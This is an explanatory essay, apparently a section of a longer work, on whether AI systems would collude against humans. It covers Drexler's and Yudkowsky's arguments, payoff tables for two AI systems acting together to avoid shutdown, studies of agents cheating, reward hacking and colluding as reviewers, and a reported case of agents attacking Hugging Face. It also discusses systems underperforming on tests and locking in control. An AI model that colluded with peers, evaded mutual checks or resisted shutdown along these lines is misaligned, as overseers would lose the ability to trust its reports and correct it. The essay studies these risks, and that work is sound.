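Cicero followed human suggestions slightly more often than suggestions from its own copies, so the persuasion figures give no sign that the copies favoured one another. But these figures measure influence on orders, not who gained. The experiments in which language models preferred models from their own company, or grouped themselves by family name, had no human players, so they cannot show whether a model would choose an AI ally over a human one. To test this, an experimenter would have to give a model equally useful human and AI potential allies, tell it which are which, and compare its choices with those it makes in games where it does not know.

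### Designing a fair mixed test

A fair test should run the same game with identities hidden, with true labels and with shuffled labels, as in the experiments on model families. Human participants would need to agree beforehand that some players might be mislabeled, including humans labeled as AIs.

Humans and agents should play each country equally often, because starting positions strongly affect the result. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, humans played France 14 times but England only five.

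The number of agents should vary too, since a lone agent cannot ally with another. Three humans and four agents can form 21 pairs, of which three are two humans, six are two agents and twelve are mixed. If alliances formed at random, 57% would be mixed and 14% would join two humans, so a majority of mixed alliances would not be evidence that humans trust agents. Some games should use copies of one model and others unrelated models, to test whether agents cooperate only with players like themselves.

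A three-player game makes it easier to detect whether humans prefer to ally with each other. With two humans and one agent, random pairing would ally the two humans a third of the time. An experimenter needs about 65 games in which an alliance forms, each with different people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to one half.

The experimenter also has to measure what an alliance achieves. The joint gain of players A and B is

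(A's + B's chance of winning when they can cooperate) − (A's + B's chance when they cannot)

Suppose a human and an agent would each win 14% of games without cooperating. If they ally, the agent wins 26% and the human 10%. Together they gain 8 percentage points, but the human loses 4. The test should therefore report each ally's gain or loss as well as the total, and compare human, AI and mixed pairs. Human players would remember a position if they played it twice, so different people of similar skill should play the games with and without cooperation.

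Some games should include a version of each agent that plans its moves in the same way but cannot send messages, to separate the effects of persuasion and strategy. For the Diplodocus tournament, Bakhtin and colleagues paid human players by the hour to discourage collusion, but this also removed any financial reason to win. An experimenter could instead pay for wins and assign anonymous players to games at random, so that friends cannot easily arrange to help each other.

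## Judging what game results say about collusion outside games

An operator who cannot judge an AI system's work directly can have other AI systems check it. This protects the operator only if the checkers report what they find instead of covering for one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) lists three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail: miscoordination, conflict, and collusion, in which systems cooperate successfully but at someone else's expense.

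Results from games are some evidence about whether powerful AI systems would check one another or unite against humans, but deployed systems may differ from game players in four ways. The prize may not be fixed, the systems may be copies of one model, nobody may notice a lead until it is irreversible, and the weaker parties may have no way to act.

### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for selfish AI systems far more capable than any human. He answers that designers can choose the conditions under which the systems work, an argument he adapted from his earlier report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

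| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | How a designer could arrange it |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| Partial collusion is enough | One defector ruins it | Employ many critics, any of which could expose a false answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Give proposers and critics conflicting aims |
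| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Connect only the systems that need to exchange information |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions with limited visibility | Use fixed models that keep no record of earlier problems |
| Everyone knows these circumstances | Systems lack shared strategic knowledge | Train each system on what its task requires |

Drexler points out that designers have ordinary reasons to use competing proposals and independent critics, since these also improve the answers. In larger projects, humans would choose among the proposed plans and specialised agents would carry out the steps. He argues that such arrangements are possible, so an example of two identical systems colluding over an open channel does not refute him.

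Suppose 20 systems could deceive their operator, but a report from any one of them would expose the deception. If each stays silent with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the deception survives with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If successful deception is worth *V* to each system and exposure is worth nothing, a system that stays silent expects 0.95¹⁹ × *V*, or about 0.38*V*. It does better to report if the operator offers a reward worth more than that. With only two systems, the reward would have to exceed 0.95*V*.

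The larger group is easier to break up because each member has more partners to doubt. If every system were certain that the others would stay silent, staying silent would be worth the full *V*, and none would break its silence for the smaller reward, however many systems there were.

### Why capable systems might cooperate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that operators could not rely on this doubt. If 20 systems much smarter than humans would all gain by cooperating, he says, humans should not expect to find a set-up that makes the systems betray one another. The systems could predict each other's reasoning and cooperate with any partner that seemed likely enough to do the same, which in the example would push the probability of silence from 0.95 towards 1. Humans could not join the agreement because they could not predict the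 systems well enough to know whose promises to trust.

Yudkowsky accepts that operators might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but he doubts that those systems could protect people from the stronger ones developers would build soon afterwards. Drexler thinks they could, by helping to design defences and testing them against simulated attacks.

The essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes another route to cooperation. Agents should become more alike as they reason better, because a given goal in a given situation has a correct action and they make fewer of the mistakes that set them apart. The essay treats this argument as plausible, but its conclusion that AI systems with different goals would unite against humans does not depend on it.

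However, similar reasoning is not enough to produce an alliance. Two perfect poker players reason identically and still try to take each other's money. To predict a partner, a system must also know the partner's goals and situation, which the designers Drexler describes would try to withhold. Nobody can yet test whether they could withhold enough from a superintelligent system.

Experiments with today's agents can't settle whether agents will collude outside games either. The AI company Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, but have trouble dealing with distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals. If agents fail to collude now, that may be because they lack a skill that later systems will have.

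### When the prize can grow

In a winner-take-all game with three equal players, an AI system has no reason to prefer another AI system to a human as an ally, since any two players can take the prize. Outside games, two AI systems may share an interest in surviving. Suppose humans will switch off both systems unless the systems act together, and that if the systems do, a coin toss decides which one gets control. The table shows the payoffs to systems A and B under two assumptions about their goals.

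| Outcome | Exactly opposed goals (A, B) | Different goals (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| A gets control | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| B gets control | −1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A coin toss decides | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Two AI systems with exactly opposite goals gain nothing by acting together, but if their goals are merely different, each gains 1/2, even though both want sole control. Rivalry therefore prevents an alliance against humans only if it is extreme, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers know how to train two systems to have exactly opposite goals. Rewarding one system for finding the other's mistakes makes them opponents in that task, but they may still have a common interest in what happens afterwards.

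Humans also have something to offer when cooperation can enlarge the prize. Suppose two AI systems and a group of humans can produce benefits worth 2 if all three work together, while any two can secure only 1 without the third. An equal split gives each party 2/3. No pair has a reason to leave, because its members already have 4/3 between them, more than the 1 they could secure alone. The core, which was empty with a fixed prize of 1, now contains this split. Three equal parties can find such a split whenever their joint total is at least one and a half times what a pair can secure. This assumes that they can divide the benefits and trust one another to keep sharing them.

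Games with a fixed prize may therefore exaggerate how soon two AI allies would turn on each other and how much they would gain by excluding humans. But agents can be willing to collude without a fixed prize. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered their secret tools in Cleanup, a game in which players manage a common resource and have partly shared interests, and found that agents voluntarily colluded there too.

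### Copies and shared faults

The calculation with 20 systems assumed that each decides independently. If they are copies of one model, receive the same information and always make the same choice, the deception survives with probability 0.95 instead of 0.36, so the extra 19 copies provide no protection. The same fault produces the same action in every copy, even if they exchange no messages and don't intend to cooperate.

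*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026) gives some idea of how much agents' misconduct depends on their model. The study used 420 teams, in which agents worked beside a peer that was silent, honest or cheating. Each percentage in the first three columns comes from 60 agents in 20 teams.

| Model | Cheated beside a silent peer | Beside an honest peer | Beside a cheating peer | Read the peer's message |
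|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 45% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 73% | 77% | 88% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78% | 73% | 90% | 85% |

Whether an agent cheated depended far more on its model than on its peer. Agents cheated 66% of the time beside a cheating peer and 56% beside an honest one, but most of this gap comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Among the other six models, the gap is about 3 percentage points. Every GPT-5.6 Sol agent cheated although none had read the peer's message, so an investigator who counted matching violations could mistake a shared tendency for collusion. Having copies of that model check one another on this task would probably help little.

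A count of cheaters in a large network can mislead in the same way. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each with six neighbours. Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, so the researchers also ran teams of 7 and 256 with no planted cheater to test whether team size or seeing honest teammates fail could explain this early cheating.

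In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while cheating on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reports in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation considers this attack and two other cases, including one in which Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing an open-source maintainer to accept malware. He concludes that agents that are safe individually may not be safe in a group, and that misaligned behaviour arising during a task may be correlated across copies. These incidents show that harmful coordination can happen outside games, but not how often it does, because researchers study the cases in which something went wrong.

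### Agents that stop checking each other

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies a situation closer to ordinary office work, with no winner. Two agents each check a piece of code, exchange evidence, and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only after seeing its partner's complete log, which is at least 2,000 characters long. But the agents can send only two rounds of 200 characters, so they can follow this rule only by rejecting everything. A verdict earns 10 points if it matches whether the partner did the task properly, so accepting usually earns more points.

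An episode counts as collusive when both agents accept. Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs per model after each pair's second collusive episode, then replayed each history with one thing changed. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive, and the same share for new pairs that never received a reward.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
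|---|---|---|---|
| Never rewarded | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the behaviour, but the agents' memories kept it going. When one agent got a new partner and the reward stopped, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, but the experienced agent still accepted it in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Erasing part of the memory usually did not stop the behaviour.

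Cahyono also tested one form of diversity by giving experienced agents a partner running a different model while the reward continued. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. In the combined results for new pairs, mixed models colluded within five episodes in 38 of 90 runs (42%) and identical models in 21 of 45 (47%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. Using models from different companies is therefore not enough to prevent collusion.

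This does not refute Drexler, because the game has several conditions that he says make collusion easier. It has only two agents, who make repeated decisions and remember the results, and neither earns anything by exposing the other. The effect of erasing both agents' memories supports his advice to use systems that keep no record of earlier problems.

It is also unclear how much of the behaviour was collusion. A judge found an explicit agreement at the start of only nine of the 45 histories. In the others, each agent may have decided separately that a summary was good enough. The experienced agents kept accepting a newcomer's work without getting the same in return, which suggests a habit more than a pact. Cahyono likewise says they learned a belief that does not depend on the partner.

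When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faulty work, the experienced agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. The study used one type of task and selected pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, so its rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general.

Removing the obstacle may not work for every agent. *PROVE* (2026) studied reviewers in a similar task, with and without a limit on sending the log. Even without the limit, untrained agents accepted work without having received the log in 47.5% of verdicts. Reinforcement learning reduced this to 33.0%. With the limit, any acceptance was a violation, and training cut collusion from 65% to 1% on ten task sequences held out from training. Across both versions, the share of defective work that the agents rejected rose from 25% to 70%. Training may have reduced collusion more with the limit because an agent can learn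 to reject work whenever a log is missing without learning to ask for one.

### Leads that stay hidden or become permanent

Diplomacy players can see who is ahead by counting supply centres. A lead in AI can be harder to see, because a developer may keep its strongest model private and a system may perform below its real ability when people test it. Rivals must notice a lead before they can stop the leader, and a public ranking of released models won't show them the lead if the most capable model is missing.

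Drexler's conditions limit what AI systems can observe, which makes it harder for them to coordinate but also harder for an honest system to notice that others are colluding. The designer therefore has to let auditors observe more than the systems they audit can, and also prevent the auditors from joining the collusion.

A permanent lead also removes the threats that can hold an alliance together. In repeated games, an ally may stay loyal because betrayal would drive away future partners. If one betrayal would give a system lasting control, it would not need future partners, so the prospect of losing them would not deter it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, examine whether artificial general intelligence could make institutions extremely stable. They list foreign intervention and the ageing and death of rulers among the past sources of instability. An institution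 run by AI systems would not lose its rulers to old age, and it would face foreign intervention only if it had rivals strong enough to intervene.

Researchers can restart So Long Sucker or Diplomacy after a player wins, so players can learn to recognise a dangerous lead by losing repeatedly. People could not learn this way from a permanent loss of control.

### Parties that cannot act

Game designers give every player moves, and usually enough strength that at least one other player has to take them into account. Humans facing much more capable AI systems might have nothing to contribute to an alliance and no way to block one. Rivalry among the AI systems would not necessarily protect humans. European powers competed with one another in the late nineteenth century and still divided most of Africa among themselves.

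Cahyono's newcomers could at least prevent a joint acceptance by rejecting. A refusal like this protects people only if the operator requires both reviewers to approve the work, because otherwise the experienced agent can approve it alone. An honest agent's report of misconduct also achieves little unless someone who can stop the work reads it.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Game theory supports doing this before anyone dominates, because the others can't stop a leader without enough combined strength, though strength alone doesn't guarantee that they will.

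### Which inferences carry over

A mathematical result about coalitions applies outside games wherever its assumptions hold. Experimental results are less certain to apply, because a model's behaviour can change with the prompt, the partners and the reward.

| Result from games | Warranted inference | What remains an analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Two players can gain from a pact when neither can gain alone | Testing systems one at a time can miss what a group could do | The size of the gain in a particular workplace or market |
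| Language models can plan lies and make secret deals | A developer should not assume that its models are incapable of this | How often they will do it at work |
| Rivals for one prize often betray each other | Different goals can make an alliance unstable | That AI systems would split up before harming humans |
| Players sometimes unite against a leader | Stopping a leader requires detection, strength and joint action | That companies, states or AI systems would do so in time |
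| Models sometimes favour others from the same company | An evaluation should check for correlated judgments | That these models would form a faction against humans |

Of the results from these games, rates of collusion transfer least well to other settings. Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted Zeng and Rudzicz's secret channel depended on how they described it, so the acceptance rate for one description would poorly predict how the model would behave at a bank or in a laboratory.

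Researchers could test Drexler's proposal more directly by extending Cahyono's task. They could add reviewers rewarded for exposing unverified approvals, then vary the number of reviewers, whether they are copies, what they can say to one another and how much they remember. If adding different reviewers made collusion rarer but adding copies did not, that would support Drexler's emphasis on diversity. If more capable models colluded more often under the same restrictions, that would support Yudkowsky's warning that safeguards that work on today's systems may fail on stronger ones.
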